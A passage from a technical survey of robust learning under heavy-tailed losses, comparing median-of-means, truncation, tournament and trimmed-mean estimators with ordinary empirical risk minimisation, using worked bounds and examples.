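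Too many blocks also do harm, because the median of short block averages can be far from the mean. Consider a predictor whose loss is $\sqrt{2mv}$ with probability $1/(2m)$ and 0 otherwise. Its variance is at most $v$ and its risk is $\sqrt{v/(2m)}$. About 61% of blocks contain no large loss, so when there are many blocks the median is almost always 0. The predictor then looks perfect, although the error is

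$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{2m}}=\sqrt{\frac{vK}{2n}}.$$

The term $\sqrt{32vK/n}$ in the theorem is therefore of the right order, at 8 times the error in this example. With $n=10{,}000$ and $v=1$, that error is 0.035 for 24 blocks and 0.22 for 1,000.

The bias is smaller for less extreme losses. If the loss has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the median of the averages over blocks of $m$ observations is about $1-1/(3m)$. In a sample of 10,000, it falls below the mean by about 0.003 with 100 blocks and 0.033 with 1,000. With blocks of one observation, the estimate is close to 0.69, and the method would select this predictor over one whose loss is always 0.8.

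The theorem ties the number of blocks $K$ to the confidence level. A user who chooses 800 blocks to guard against 1% corruption gets an error bound proportional to $\sqrt{800\,v/n}$, even if a 5% failure probability would be acceptable and the data turn out clean.

### Estimators between Catoni's and the median of means

Minsker separates the two choices by adding a truncation scale $\tau$. The estimate of $R(f)$ is the value of $y$ that minimises

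$$\sum_{j=1}^K\rho\Big(\frac{\sqrt m\,(\bar f_j-y)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is a convex, even function that is quadratic near zero and linear far away. Huber's loss is an example: it equals $x^2/2$ for $|x|\le1$ and $|x|-\frac12$ beyond. Taking $\rho(x)=x^2$ would give the plain average, and $\rho(x)=|x|$ the median of means.

Block averages and truncation limit the influence of extreme losses in different ways. With $m=1$ and $\tau$ of order $\sqrt{vn}$, the estimator truncates single losses about as gently as Catoni's does. With long blocks and $\tau$ of order $\sqrt v$, it truncates block averages more than about one standard deviation from the centre and behaves like the median of means. Its bias is then small because averages over long blocks are nearly symmetrically distributed.

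The derivative of $\rho$ has slope at most 1, so the equation for the estimate has no jumps. The proof can then compare functions directly, without counting blocks. With $m=1$, $\tau=\sqrt{vn/\log(1/\delta)}$ and a large enough sample, Minsker's theorem gives

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|\hat\mu_f-R(f)|\le C\Big(\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[\hat R(f)-R(f)\big]+\sqrt{\frac{v\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\Big)$$

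with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Symmetrisation bounds the expected supremum by $2\mathcal R_n$. So a truncation estimator much like Catoni's also has a bound in which complexity and confidence add, and the losses of two predictors need not differ by a bounded amount, as Theorem 1 of 2015 requires.

If the third moment is finite and $\tau$ is of order $\sqrt v$, the same bound holds for any $K$ that is large but well below $\sqrt n$, simultaneously for every $\delta$ down to $e^{-cK}$, where $c$ is a constant. In this range, using more blocks protects against more corruption without increasing the error on clean data. The bound for the plain median of means cannot guarantee this.

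The user must choose $\tau$, which requires some knowledge of the variance. When only the variance is finite and $m=1$, Minsker's suitable values of $\tau$ are all of order $\sqrt{vn/\log(1/\delta)}$. If the third moment is also finite, any $\tau$ between $(n/\log(1/\delta))^{1/4}$ and $(n/\log(1/\delta))^{1/2}$ standard deviations will do, ignoring constants. With 10,000 observations and $\delta=5\%$, this range is 7.6 to 58. Below it, the bias from truncation dominates, and above it, extreme losses have too much influence. Oliveira and Resende object both to the need for approximate knowledge of the largest variance in the class and to the assumptions beyond second moments.

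### When the excess risk shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$

All the bounds so far rely on the factor-two inequality and so stop at $n^{-1/2}$ when the losses are noisy. Mathieu and Minsker (2021), in *Excess risk bounds in robust empirical risk minimization*, obtain faster rates for Minsker's estimators under an extra condition that statisticians call Bernstein's condition:

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(f(X)-f^*(X)\big)\le D^2\big(R(f)-R(f^*)\big)$$

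for some constant $D$ and every $f$ with small excess risk. It says that a nearly optimal predictor has nearly the same losses as the best one. Squared loss with constant predictions satisfies it if the class contains $\mathbb EY$. The difference between the losses of $c$ and $\mathbb EY$ has variance $4(c-\mathbb EY)^2\operatorname{Var}(Y)$, which is exactly $4\operatorname{Var}(Y)$ times the excess risk. Logistic regression with bounded predictions satisfies the condition too.

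Under this condition, the noise that two nearly optimal predictors share cancels when we compare their average losses. Robust estimates are not linear, so the cancellation is incomplete. Mathieu and Minsker approximate each estimate by an average of smoothly truncated terms and bound the remainder. Their excess risk is the classical rate for the problem, of order $h/n$ for linear regression with $h$ coefficients, plus a contribution from the remainder that depends on the moments of the loss:

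| Assumptions | Method | Added error | At $n=10{,}000$ | Added by corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | One step | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.01 | $\eta^{1/2}$ |
| Finite variance, Bernstein's condition | One step | $n^{-2/3}$ | 0.002 | $\eta^{2/3}$ |
| Fourth moment, Bernstein's condition | One step | $n^{-3/4}$ | 0.001 | $\eta^{3/4}$ |
| Fourth moment, Bernstein's condition | Two steps | $n^{-1}$ | 0.0001 | $\eta$ |

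The entries omit constants and the factor that depends on $\delta$. A one-step method converges faster than $n^{-1/2}$ only if the classical rate of the problem is also faster than $n^{-1/2}$.

The user can reach $n^{-3/4}$ with blocks of about $\sqrt n$ observations and $\tau$ of order $\sqrt v$, or with single observations and $\tau$ of order $\sqrt v\,n^{1/4}$. Neither choice depends on the complexity of the class. Single observations with $\tau$ of order $\sqrt v\,n^{1/3}$ are enough to reach $n^{-2/3}$.

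The two-step method splits the sample in half. On one half it computes a one-step minimiser $\hat f_1$ and keeps only the functions whose estimated risk is close to that of $\hat f_1$. On the other half it minimises a robust estimate of the risk difference $R(f)-R(\hat f_1)$ over the functions it kept. Under Bernstein's condition these differences have a small variance, so both the scale $\tau$ and the remainder can be much smaller. But the user must supply a bound on the excess risk of $\hat f_1$, which depends on $D$, $v$ and the complexity of the class. Mathieu and Minsker concede that this is restrictive and leave adaptive choices to other work.

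The moment assumptions are strong for a method meant for heavy tails. A finite fourth moment of the squared loss requires a finite eighth moment of the noise, which the linear regression result assumes along with bounded inputs and coefficients. Share returns, with a tail index near 3, do not have a finite fourth moment. The logistic regression example also has bounded inputs, so the loss is bounded and the result is useful against corrupted data rather than heavy tails.

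### What direct minimisation loses in large samples

*Asymptotic normality of robust risk minimizers* (Minsker, 2020) compares limiting variances in problems with a fixed, finite number of parameters. This comparison can show whether a robust method uses clean data inefficiently, which a bound with unspecified constants cannot. Directly minimising the robust risk estimate gives asymptotically normal parameter estimates, but often with a larger variance than ERM. The normality result requires $K$ to grow more slowly than $m$ when the loss has a third moment, and hence more slowly than $\sqrt n$. With fewer moments, the limit on $K$ is tighter.

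In linear regression with centred inputs and independent noise, the variance increases by the factor

$$\frac{\mathbb E\,\rho''(G)^2}{\big(\mathbb E\,\rho''(G)\big)^2},$$

where $G$ is a centred Gaussian variable whose standard deviation is that of the loss divided by $\tau$. For Huber's loss, which is slightly less smooth than the theorem requires, $\rho''$ is 1 on $[-1,1]$ and 0 elsewhere, so the factor is $1/\mathbb P(|G|\le1)$. If $\tau$ equals the standard deviation of the loss, this is $1/0.68\approx1.46$. The reason is that a block whose average loss lies more than one standard deviation from the centre has no influence on the parameters, and about 32% of blocks are of this kind. A larger $\tau$ removes the penalty but makes the estimator less robust.

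The penalty disappears when the method applies the robust estimator to the blockwise difference between two predictors' losses, and picks the predictor whose largest estimated excess loss over any other is smallest. In the same paper Minsker proves that this min-max version has the same limiting variance as ERM. The result for direct minimisation requires the loss itself to have a finite variance, but the consistency of the min-max version does not.

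## Comparing predictors in pairs

To choose a predictor, we only need to know which of any two is better, and this can be much easier to estimate than how good each one is. If two predictors nearly agree, their losses on the same claim are also close, so the difference between the losses varies little even when each loss varies a great deal. Minimising a robust estimate of the risk loses some of this benefit, because the noise that two predictors share does not cancel completely. We can instead apply the robust estimator to the difference between the losses.

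### The gain for squared loss

Let $\mathcal G$ be a class of predictors, $\ell_g(X)=(g(Z)-Y)^2$ the squared loss of the predictor $g$, and $g^*$ the best predictor in the class. Write $\xi=Y-g^*(Z)$ for the residual of $g^*$. Expanding the square gives

$$\ell_g-\ell_{g^*}=(g-g^*)^2-2\xi\,(g-g^*).$$

The term $(g-g^*)^2$ is the quadratic part, and the other term is the multiplier part, in which the noise multiplies the difference between the predictors. Both shrink as $g$ approaches $g^*$. The loss $\ell_g$ always contains $\xi^2$, so its variance does not shrink.

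Let $\|g-g^*\|$ be the root mean square difference $(\mathbb E(g(Z)-g^*(Z))^2)^{1/2}$, and suppose for now that $\xi$ is independent of $Z$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The excess risk of $g$ is then $\|g-g^*\|^2$. If the noise is Gaussian and $g$ differs from $g^*$ by $0.1\sigma$ at every input, the excess risk is $0.01\sigma^2$. The difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of $0.2\sigma^2$, so the standard error of its average equals the excess risk at 400 observations. The loss of $g^*$ alone has a standard deviation of $1.41\sigma^2$, and estimating its mean to the same accuracy takes 20,000 observations.

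More generally, a predictor at distance $t$ from the best one has excess risk $t^2$, and the average loss difference between the two has a standard error of about $2\sigma t/\sqrt n$. The excess risk exceeds this error once $t$ is above $2\sigma/\sqrt n$, so only predictors with an excess risk below about $4\sigma^2/n$ remain hard to tell from the best one. If we instead estimate each risk separately, the error is of order $\sigma^2/\sqrt n$ however close the two predictors are.

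The comparison also needs fewer moments, because the multiplier part has finite variance whenever the noise does. The squared loss itself requires a fourth moment.

If the noise depends on $Z$, the multiplier part can have a non-zero mean. In a convex class, which contains every weighted average of two of its members, this does no harm. The mean of $\xi(g-g^*)$ cannot be positive there, because otherwise a small step from $g^*$ towards $g$ would lower the risk. Hence

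$$R(g)-R(g^*)\ge\|g-g^*\|^2 .$$

When the class is not convex, two very different predictors can have almost the same risk. Suppose the class contains only the constants 0 and 1, and $\mathbb EY=0.51$. The risks differ by 0.02, but the loss difference is $2Y-1$, whose variance is $4\operatorname{Var}(Y)$, so comparing the two predictors directly gains little.

### The median-of-means tournament

*Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2016) turned these comparisons into a learning method. The user fixes a target accuracy $r$ for the distance to $g^*$, which corresponds to an excess risk of order $r^2$, and splits the sample into three equal parts. The method then runs a match between every two predictors in the class.

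The method uses the first part of the sample to decide which matches take place. For a pair $g,g'$, it splits the inputs into blocks of a fixed length, averages $|g(Z_i)-g'(Z_i)|$ over each block, and takes the median of these averages. If the median is below a constant multiple of $r$, the match is a draw. Without this check, the result of a match between $g^*$ and a close neighbour would be nearly random, and a single defeat would eliminate $g^*$.

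The second part of the sample, split into $K$ blocks, decides the remaining matches. The predictor with the smaller average loss on a block wins that block, and a predictor that wins more than half of the blocks wins the match. A predictor qualifies for the last round if it loses no match. With high probability, $g^*$ wins all of its remaining matches. So $g^*$ qualifies, and every other qualifier must have drawn with it and lies within a constant multiple of $r$ of $g^*$.

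At distance $t\ge r$, the quadratic part of the identity has mean $t^2$, and the multiplier part, averaged over a block of $m$ observations, has standard deviation $2\sigma t/\sqrt m$. The block average therefore has the correct sign on most blocks once $m$ is a large enough multiple of $\sigma^2/r^2$, so $K$ can be of order $nr^2/\sigma^2$. As with a single mean, the failure probability decreases exponentially in $K$.

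A predictor close to $g^*$ can still have a large excess risk. Suppose the class consists of the constants in $[0,1]$ and $\mathbb EY=2$. Then $g^*=1$, and the constant 0.9 lies at distance 0.1, but its excess risk is $1.1^2-1^2=0.21$, not 0.01. The third part of the sample serves to remove such predictors. In this round, which Lugosi and Mendelson call the champions league, a qualifier $g$ wins its home match against $g'$ if the block average of

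$$2\,(g'(Z_i)-g(Z_i))\,(g(Z_i)-Y_i)$$

is above a small negative threshold, of order $-r^2$, on more than half of the blocks. This average is the slope of the block's squared loss as we start to move from $g$ towards $g'$. A strongly negative slope means that $g'$ lies in a direction of improvement. The method returns any qualifier that wins all its home matches. With high probability $g^*$ is one of them, and any other winner has a slope towards $g^*$ that is at worst of order $-r^2$. Since the risk is convex, its excess risk is at most of order $r^2$.

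Their theorem for convex classes assumes that the fourth moments of the residuals $g(Z)-Y$ and of the differences between predictors are comparable to their second moments. For every $r$ above a threshold that depends on the class, the excess risk is at most of order $r^2$ with probability at least

$$1-\exp\big(-c_0\,n\min\{1,r^2/\sigma^2\}\big).$$

Requiring a failure probability of at most $\delta$ therefore adds a term of order $\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)/n$ to the error bound. Lugosi and Mendelson also show that no method that must work for Gaussian noise can improve on this term by more than a constant factor. When the noise is independent of the inputs, the noise needs only a finite variance and the class need not be convex. The last round is also unnecessary in this case, because excess risk equals squared distance.

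### Minimising the largest estimated difference

The tournament needs the target $r$, three subsamples and a distance check. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, found a simpler method that needs none of these. Since expectations are linear, $g^*$ minimises not only the risk but also the largest expected difference $\mathbb E(\ell_g-\ell_{g'})$ over all rivals $g'$. Replacing the expectation with the median of means over $K$ blocks gives the estimator

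$$\hat g\in\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{g'\in\mathcal G}\ \operatorname{MOM}_K(\ell_g-\ell_{g'}).$$

With $K=1$ this is ordinary ERM. For larger $K$ it generally differs from the minimiser of $\operatorname{MOM}_K(\ell_g)$.

The proof needs two facts about comparisons with $g^*$, which hold together with high probability for some distance $r$ and margin $b>0$:

- $\operatorname{MOM}_K(\ell_g-\ell_{g^*})>b$ for every $g$ farther than $r$ from $g^*$;
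- $\operatorname{MOM}_K(\ell_g-\ell_{g^*})\ge-b$ for every $g$ within $r$ of $g^*$.

Swapping two predictors only changes the sign of the estimated difference in their losses, so no rival beats $g^*$ by more than $b$. The largest estimated difference between $\hat g$ and any rival is no greater than the largest for $g^*$, so $\operatorname{MOM}_K(\ell_{\hat g}-\ell_{g^*})\le b$. Every predictor farther than $r$ from $g^*$ violates this inequality, so $\hat g$ lies within $r$ of $g^*$.

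In a convex class it is enough to check the distant predictors at distance exactly $r$. If $g-g^*=a(\bar g-g^*)$ with $a>1$ and $\bar g$ at distance $r$, then

$$\ell_g-\ell_{g^*}=a^2(\bar g-g^*)^2-2a\,\xi(\bar g-g^*)\ \ge\ a\,(\ell_{\bar g}-\ell_{g^*}).$$

The comparison thus only becomes clearer farther from $g^*$. The method also controls the excess risk without an extra round, because its estimate of the loss difference already includes the slope that the champions league tests.

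Lecué and Lerasle add, without giving the argument, that minimising $\operatorname{MOM}_K(\ell_g)$ directly cannot reach the best rates. This can be true only as a worst-case claim, because Minsker's limit theorem implies that direct minimisation has an excess risk of order $1/n$ in some problems.

### The small-ball condition and the two critical radii

For the comparison to succeed, the quadratic part has to be large enough on most blocks. Heavy tails do not threaten this, because very large values of $(g-g^*)^2$ only help. The danger is a difference that is zero on nearly all inputs and large on a few, since most blocks may then miss it. The ratio

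$$\theta_0=\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac{\|g-g^*\|}{\mathbb E|g(Z)-g^*(Z)|}$$

measures this danger. It is at least 1, and for linear predictors with Gaussian inputs it equals $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$.

Let $D=g-g^*$. The average of $|D|$ over a block of length $m$ has mean at least $\|D\|/\theta_0$ and variance at most $\|D\|^2/m$. By Chebyshev's inequality, this average falls below $\|D\|/(2\theta_0)$ with probability at most $4\theta_0^2/m$. If it does not, the average of $D^2$ is at least $\|D\|^2/(4\theta_0^2)$, because it is at least the square of the average of $|D|$. Blocks a few times longer than $4\theta_0^2$ are therefore enough to make this lower bound likely on each block.

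A finite $\theta_0$ is equivalent to the small-ball condition, which requires that every difference $D$ exceed a fixed fraction of its own size with at least a fixed probability. For any $\kappa<1/\theta_0$, splitting $\mathbb E|D|$ at the level $\kappa\|D\|$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb P\big(|D|\ge\kappa\|D\|\big)\ge(1/\theta_0-\kappa)^2 .$$

The condition requires no moments of $D$ above the second, but rare features can make $\theta_0$ large. Suppose the insurer's linear predictor includes an indicator for a type of policy that 1% of customers hold. Two predictors that differ only in that coefficient have $\|D\|$ proportional to $\sqrt{0.01}$ and $\mathbb E|D|$ proportional to 0.01, so $\theta_0$ is at least 10. Lecué and Lerasle's theorem requires blocks of at least $96\theta_0^2=9{,}600$ observations. With 10,000 claims, only one block fits, so the method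 reduces to ordinary ERM.

The remaining requirement is that random fluctuations, over all predictors at once, stay smaller than the quadratic part. Let $\mathcal R_n(\cdot)$ be the Rademacher complexity of a set of functions. Two critical radii mark the distances from which this holds:

$$r_q(c)=\inf\big\{r>0:\ \mathcal R_n\{g-g^*:\|g-g^*\|\le r\}\le c\,r\big\},$$
$$r_m(c)=\inf\big\{r>0:\ \mathcal R_n\{\xi(g-g^*):\|g-g^*\|\le r\}\le c\,r^2\big\}.$$

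The radius $r_q$ belongs to the quadratic part and does not depend on the noise. The radius $r_m$ belongs to the multiplier part, and its threshold is $r^2$ because the noise term must be small compared with the squared distance. Both radii depend only on the predictors near $g^*$, so a very noisy or very bad predictor far away does not affect them. This is an advantage over the uniform median-of-means bound, whose complexity and variance terms cover the whole class.

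### Two bounds

Lecué and Lerasle assume that the variance of $\xi(g-g^*)$ is at most $\theta_m^2\|g-g^*\|^2$ for every $g$. For noise independent of the inputs, $\theta_m=\sigma$. Let $r^*$ be the larger of $r_q(1/(384\theta_0))$ and $r_m(1/(6144\theta_0^2))$, and let

$$r_K^2=393{,}216\,\theta_0^4\,\theta_m^2\,\frac Kn .$$

For every $K$ that is at least $8\eta n$, at most $n/(96\theta_0^2)$, and large enough that $r_K\ge r^*$, their theorem gives

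$$R(\hat g)-R(g^*)\le\Big(1+\frac1{16\theta_0^2}\Big)r_K^2$$

with probability at least $1-2e^{-7K/9216}$. Here $\eta$ is again the fraction of corrupted observations, which may be inputs, responses or both. With a suitable $K$, and treating $\theta_0$ as a constant, the excess risk is of order $r^{*2}+\theta_m^2(\log(1/\delta)/n+\eta)$.

Oliveira and Resende keep the min-max form but replace the median of means with the trimmed mean of $\ell_g-\ell_{g'}$. At each end they discard $\eta n$ values plus the larger of $\log(3/\delta)$ and $\eta n/2$, up to rounding. For clean data and a 5% failure probability, this amounts to five observations at each end, whatever the sample size. Their bound involves the moments of the multiplier part,

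$$\kappa_p=\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac{\big(\mathbb E|\xi(g-g^*)-\mathbb E\,\xi(g-g^*)|^p\big)^{1/p}}{\|g-g^*\|}.$$

If the trimmed fraction plus $\log(3/\delta)/(2n)$ is at most $1/(96\theta_0^2)$, their Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance $\|\hat g-g^*\|$ is at most

$$\Phi=49152\,\max(r_q,16\,r_m)+49152\,\theta_0^2\Big[\inf_{1\le p\le2}\kappa_p\Big(\frac{\log(3/\delta)}n\Big)^{1-1/p}+\inf_{p\ge1}\kappa_p\,\eta^{1-1/p}\Big],$$

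with $r_q$ taken at $1/(32\theta_0)$ and $r_m$ at $1/(448\theta_0^2)$. The excess risk is at most $(1+1/(16\theta_0^2))\,\Phi^2$.

The trimmed mean helps mainly when the data are corrupted. If only $\kappa_2$ is finite, corruption adds an excess risk of order $\kappa_2^2\eta$, as it does for the median of means. If $\kappa_4$ is finite, it adds a risk of order $\kappa_4^2\eta^{3/2}$. At 0.1% corruption and ignoring constants, the added risk is 0.00003 instead of 0.001. Oliveira and Resende show, by a reduction to estimating a single mean, that this dependence on $\eta$ is the best possible.

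Both theorems allow only a small fraction of the data to be corrupted. With Gaussian inputs, Lecué and Lerasle allow at most 0.08% and Oliveira and Resende about 0.4%. Some limit of order $1/\theta_0^2$ is unavoidable. Suppose that the input vector is zero except with probability $q$, when it is Gaussian, so that $\theta_0^2=\pi/(2q)$. An adversary who can corrupt a fraction $2q$ of the data can replace every observation whose input is non-zero with one whose input is zero and whose response is pure noise. The resulting sample contains no information about the coefficients.

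### Linear regression with ten coefficients

Consider linear predictors $g(z)=\langle w,z\rangle$ with $h$ coefficients and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ that is independent of the inputs. Scale the inputs so that $\mathbb E\langle w,Z\rangle^2=\|w\|^2$ for every $w$. With random signs $s_i$, the complexity in the definition of $r_m$ is

$$\mathbb E\sup_{\|w\|\le r}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ns_i\xi_i\langle w,Z_i\rangle\Big|=r\,\mathbb E\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ns_i\xi_iZ_i\Big\|\le r\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac hn},$$

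because the squared norm of the last sum has expectation $\sigma^2h/n$. This is at most $cr^2$ as soon as $r\ge(\sigma/c)\sqrt{h/n}$, so $r_m^2$ is at most of order $\sigma^2h/n$. Without the noise, the same calculation gives $r\sqrt{h/n}$, which is below $cr$ for every $r$ if $n\ge h/c^2$. In that case $r_q=0$. With fewer observations $r_q$ can be infinite, and the theorems then give nothing. (Oliveira and Resende print the trace of the input covariance matrix in place of $h$. The two agree only for standardised inputs, and the trace would change with the units of measurement.)

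Up to constants and powers of $\theta_0$, the excess risk on clean data is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(h+\log(1/\delta))}{n}.$$

For the median of means, corruption adds $\eta n$ inside the bracket, so ten corrupted observations cost about as much as ten more coefficients.

The table compares this with the error of estimating a single risk, $\sqrt{v\log(1/\delta)/n}$, where $v=2\sigma^4$ is the variance of the loss of $g^*$ under Gaussian noise. The last row is the Chebyshev bound for ordinary least squares, $\sigma^2h/(n\delta)$, when the noise is assumed only to have finite variance. All entries are in units of $\sigma^2$, omit constants, and assume $h=10$ and $n=10{,}000$.

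| Method | $\delta=5\%$ | $\delta=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate each risk | 0.024 | 0.053 |
| Compare in pairs | 0.0013 | 0.0024 |
| Least squares (Chebyshev) | 0.02 | 1,000 |

At a 5% failure probability, comparing in pairs reduces the error about nineteenfold. The advantage grows with the sample size, because 100 times more data divides the pairwise error by 100 and the other error by 10. If the noise has no fourth moment, $v$ is infinite and the top row gives no bound, while the middle row is unchanged.

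Least squares has the right dependence on $h$ and $n$, but its weakness here is the factor $1/\delta$. Lugosi and Mendelson argue in their survey that under these assumptions it cannot guarantee an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{h/n}$ with more than constant confidence. The tournament guarantees an error of this order with a failure probability of order $e^{-ch}$, where $c$ is a constant.

### Objections and replies

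To run the tournament, the user must supply a bound on $\sigma$, the constant that relates the moments, and $r$. The smallest permitted $r$ depends on critical radii that involve the unknown $g^*$ and the distribution of the data. Lugosi and Mendelson suggest choosing $r$ by cross-validation on independent data but do not work this out.

The min-max median of means replaces $r$ with $K$, but the lower limit on $K$ also depends on the radii. Lecué and Lerasle therefore choose $K$ with a version of Lepski's method. For each number of blocks $J$, they collect the predictors whose largest estimated difference is below a threshold proportional to $J/n$. They then take the smallest $K$ for which the sets for all $J\ge K$ share a member, and return a shared member. As printed, the search starts at a value that depends on the unknown radii, but the proof also works if the search starts at $K=1$.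 The thresholds still contain $\theta_m$ and $\theta_0$, so the user needs a bound on the noise level. The trimmed version avoids most of this problem because its tuning depends only on $\eta$ and $\delta$.

**Large constants.** No theorem yet guarantees the table's orders of magnitude at $n=10{,}000$. With Gaussian inputs, $h=10$ and a failure probability of 5%, Lecué and Lerasle's condition for $r_q=0$ requires about 4.6 million observations, and their bound on the excess risk falls below the noise variance $\sigma^2$ only at about five billion. They also give the smallest permitted $K$ for this example as $h$, but their own constants make it $192h$.

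Oliveira and Resende's theorem needs only about 16,000 observations for $r_q=0$, but its bound does not fall below $\sigma^2$ until there are about $3\times10^{18}$. Part of the reason is that the theorem is stated more loosely than necessary. Their proof needs the factor of 49,152 only for the moment terms, and $\max(r_q,1756\,r_m)$ could replace the term with the radii. These changes would lower the required number of observations to about $2\times10^{13}$, which is still too large for the bound to be useful as a numerical guarantee.

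The best theoretical answer is Minsker's limit theorem for the min-max version, which shows that the true constant in large samples is close to that of least squares. The huge constants therefore come from the proofs, although the theorem does not give the sample size needed.

Comparing predictors in pairs has no efficient algorithm. A tournament over infinitely many predictors involves infinitely many matches, and Lecué and Lerasle call building such estimators "totally impossible". Their own estimator solves a min-max problem, which standard algorithms can handle when the objective is convex in $g$ and concave in $g'$. For linear predictors, $\ell_g-\ell_{g'}$ has this structure, but the median of its block means does not, because the block that attains the median changes with $g$ and $g'$.

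Lecué and Lerasle propose an iterative approximation. At each step, the algorithm finds the block whose average difference is the median for the current pair, then moves $g$ and $g'$ each down the gradient of its own loss on that block. The step for $g'$ raises the difference. Reshuffling the data into new blocks at every step keeps the iteration from settling at a poor local solution. The algorithm also helps to detect outliers, because corrupted observations rarely fall in the median block. They leave its convergence as an open question.

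Oliveira and Resende likewise state that their estimator is not efficiently computable. Their heuristics find the observations that remain after trimming for the current pair, then take a gradient step or refit by least squares using only those observations. No theorem shows that either procedure reaches the estimator to which the error bounds apply. Minimising the median of means directly has the same problem, because a median of convex functions is generally not convex.

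## When ordinary empirical risk minimisation is enough

Ordinary ERM already compares predictors in pairs, because the difference between two average losses is the average of the loss differences. Any part of the loss that two predictors share cancels, without blocks, truncation or a min-max problem. The performance of ERM therefore depends on how heavy-tailed the loss differences are, and in several standard problems these differences are bounded even though the losses are not.

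Write $P_n$ for the sample average and $P$ for the expectation, and let $\hat f$ be the function that ERM picks. Since $\hat R(\hat f)\le\hat R(f^*)$, subtracting $\hat R(\hat f)-\hat R(f^*)$ from the excess risk can only increase it, so

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le (P-P_n)(\hat f-f^*)\le\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|(P_n-P)(f-f^*)\big| .$$

Unlike the factor-two inequality, this bound contains no estimate of the risk of any single predictor.

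### The 2015 proof without truncation

The chaining step in the proof by Brownlees and colleagues bounds a similar quantity, the largest difference between $G_f$ and $G_{f^*}$. It uses only the fact that the truncation function $\phi$ has slope at most 1, which is also true of $\phi(x)=x$. With that choice, $G_f$ is $\hat R(f)-R(f)$, and the largest difference is exactly the right-hand side above.

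The same use of Bernstein's inequality and chaining then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le\frac L2\log\frac2\delta\,\big(n^{-1/2}\gamma_2(\mathcal F,d)+n^{-1}\gamma_1(\mathcal F,D)\big),$$

where $L$ is the constant from Theorem 1. The symmetrisation argument behind Theorem 2 gives, in the same way,

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le\frac{K_0}2\max\big(\Gamma_\delta,\operatorname{diam}_d\mathcal F\big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\delta)}n}.$$

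Each bound is less than half of the corresponding bound for Catoni's estimate. The term $6(\alpha v+2\log(1/\delta)/(n\alpha))$, which came from estimating the risk of $f^*$, no longer appears. The side condition is also gone, and the losses no longer need a finite variance. Letting $\alpha$ shrink to zero in the 2015 theorems does not give these bounds, even though Catoni's method then turns into ERM, because the term $2\log(1/\delta)/(n\alpha)$ grows without limit.

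Both bounds follow from the paper's lemmas, but the paper states neither. It remarks that "no such bound can hold" for ordinary ERM, because averages perform poorly under heavy tails. Read charitably, the remark is about estimating risk values, since the average loss of $f^*$ can miss its risk by $\sqrt{v/(n\delta)}$. It is false for choosing a predictor under the conditions of Theorem 1. Wherever that theorem gives a guarantee for Catoni's estimate, ERM has a smaller bound, so the theorem cannot show that truncation helps. The bounds for the median of means and for Minsker's estimators, which do not involve the supremum distance, can show an improvement over ERM.

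With squared loss, ERM even needs fewer moments than the 2015 result. If no prediction exceeds $\Delta$ in absolute value, the empirical distance depends on the data only through the average of the $Y_i^2$. By Markov's inequality this average exceeds $8\,\mathbb EY^2/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/8$, so for ERM

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le C\sqrt{\log\frac8\delta}\,\sqrt{\frac{\Delta^2+8\,\mathbb EY^2/\delta}n}\int_0^\Delta\sqrt{\log N(\mathcal G,\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon .$$

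Share returns satisfy the only moment condition required here, $\mathbb EY^2<\infty$, but not the fourth-moment condition of the 2015 result. Using the weaker condition adds a factor of $1/\sqrt\delta$ to the error bound.

### Absolute loss and clustering

If the loss differences are bounded, a shorter proof gives much smaller constants. Suppose $|f-f^*|\le b$ for every $f$ in the class. Replacing one observation changes $\sup_f(P-P_n)(f-f^*)$ by at most $2b/n$. McDiarmid's inequality and symmetrisation then give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

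$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le2\,\mathcal R_n\{f-f^*:f\in\mathcal F\}+b\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}n}.$$

For the constant predictions $c\in[0,1]$ under absolute loss, $b=1$ and the Rademacher complexity is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$. With probability at least 95%, the excess risk is at most $3.45/\sqrt n$. This bound falls below 1 at 12 observations, compared with 4,100 for the median-of-means bound and 15 million for Theorem 1. At $n=10{,}000$ the bound is 0.034. The claims may have any distribution. Even if their mean is infinite, the difference $|Y-c|-|Y-c^*|$ is bounded, so its expectation, the excess risk, is finite.

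Zhang and Zhou published this result for linear predictors with bounded inputs. If $B$ is the largest norm of the coefficients times the largest norm of the inputs, they prove that ERM with absolute loss has an excess risk of at most

$$\frac{4B}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(1/\delta)}\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. They assume nothing about the response and give the same reason, that it cancels in the analysis. The general bound above, with $b=2B$, reproduces their confidence term exactly and halves the other one. Neither depends on the number of coefficients.

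Bounded differences also protect ERM against corrupted data. If an adversary replaces $\eta n$ observations with others that satisfy the same bound, the difference in empirical risk between any predictor and $f^*$ changes by at most $2b\eta$. In the example, 1% corruption therefore adds at most 0.02 to the excess risk, however extreme the false claims are.

Clustering with unsquared distance works the same way, because its loss differences are bounded too. With $k$ centres in a ball of radius $\rho$ in $\mathbb R^h$ we can take $b=2\rho$, and the excess risk of ERM is at most of order

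$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{hk}n}+\rho\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n},$$

without any moment assumption. The 2015 theorem for Catoni's estimate also requires the ball, and it assumes a finite second moment and multiplies the whole bound by $\log(1/\delta)$. Brownlees and colleagues saw "no hope" of extending the known $n^{-1/2}$ rates for ERM to data with only a second moment. For the distance loss that they analyse, the extension holds. With squared distance the loss differences grow with the distance of the point from the origin, and the argument fails.

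### Averages that err in one direction

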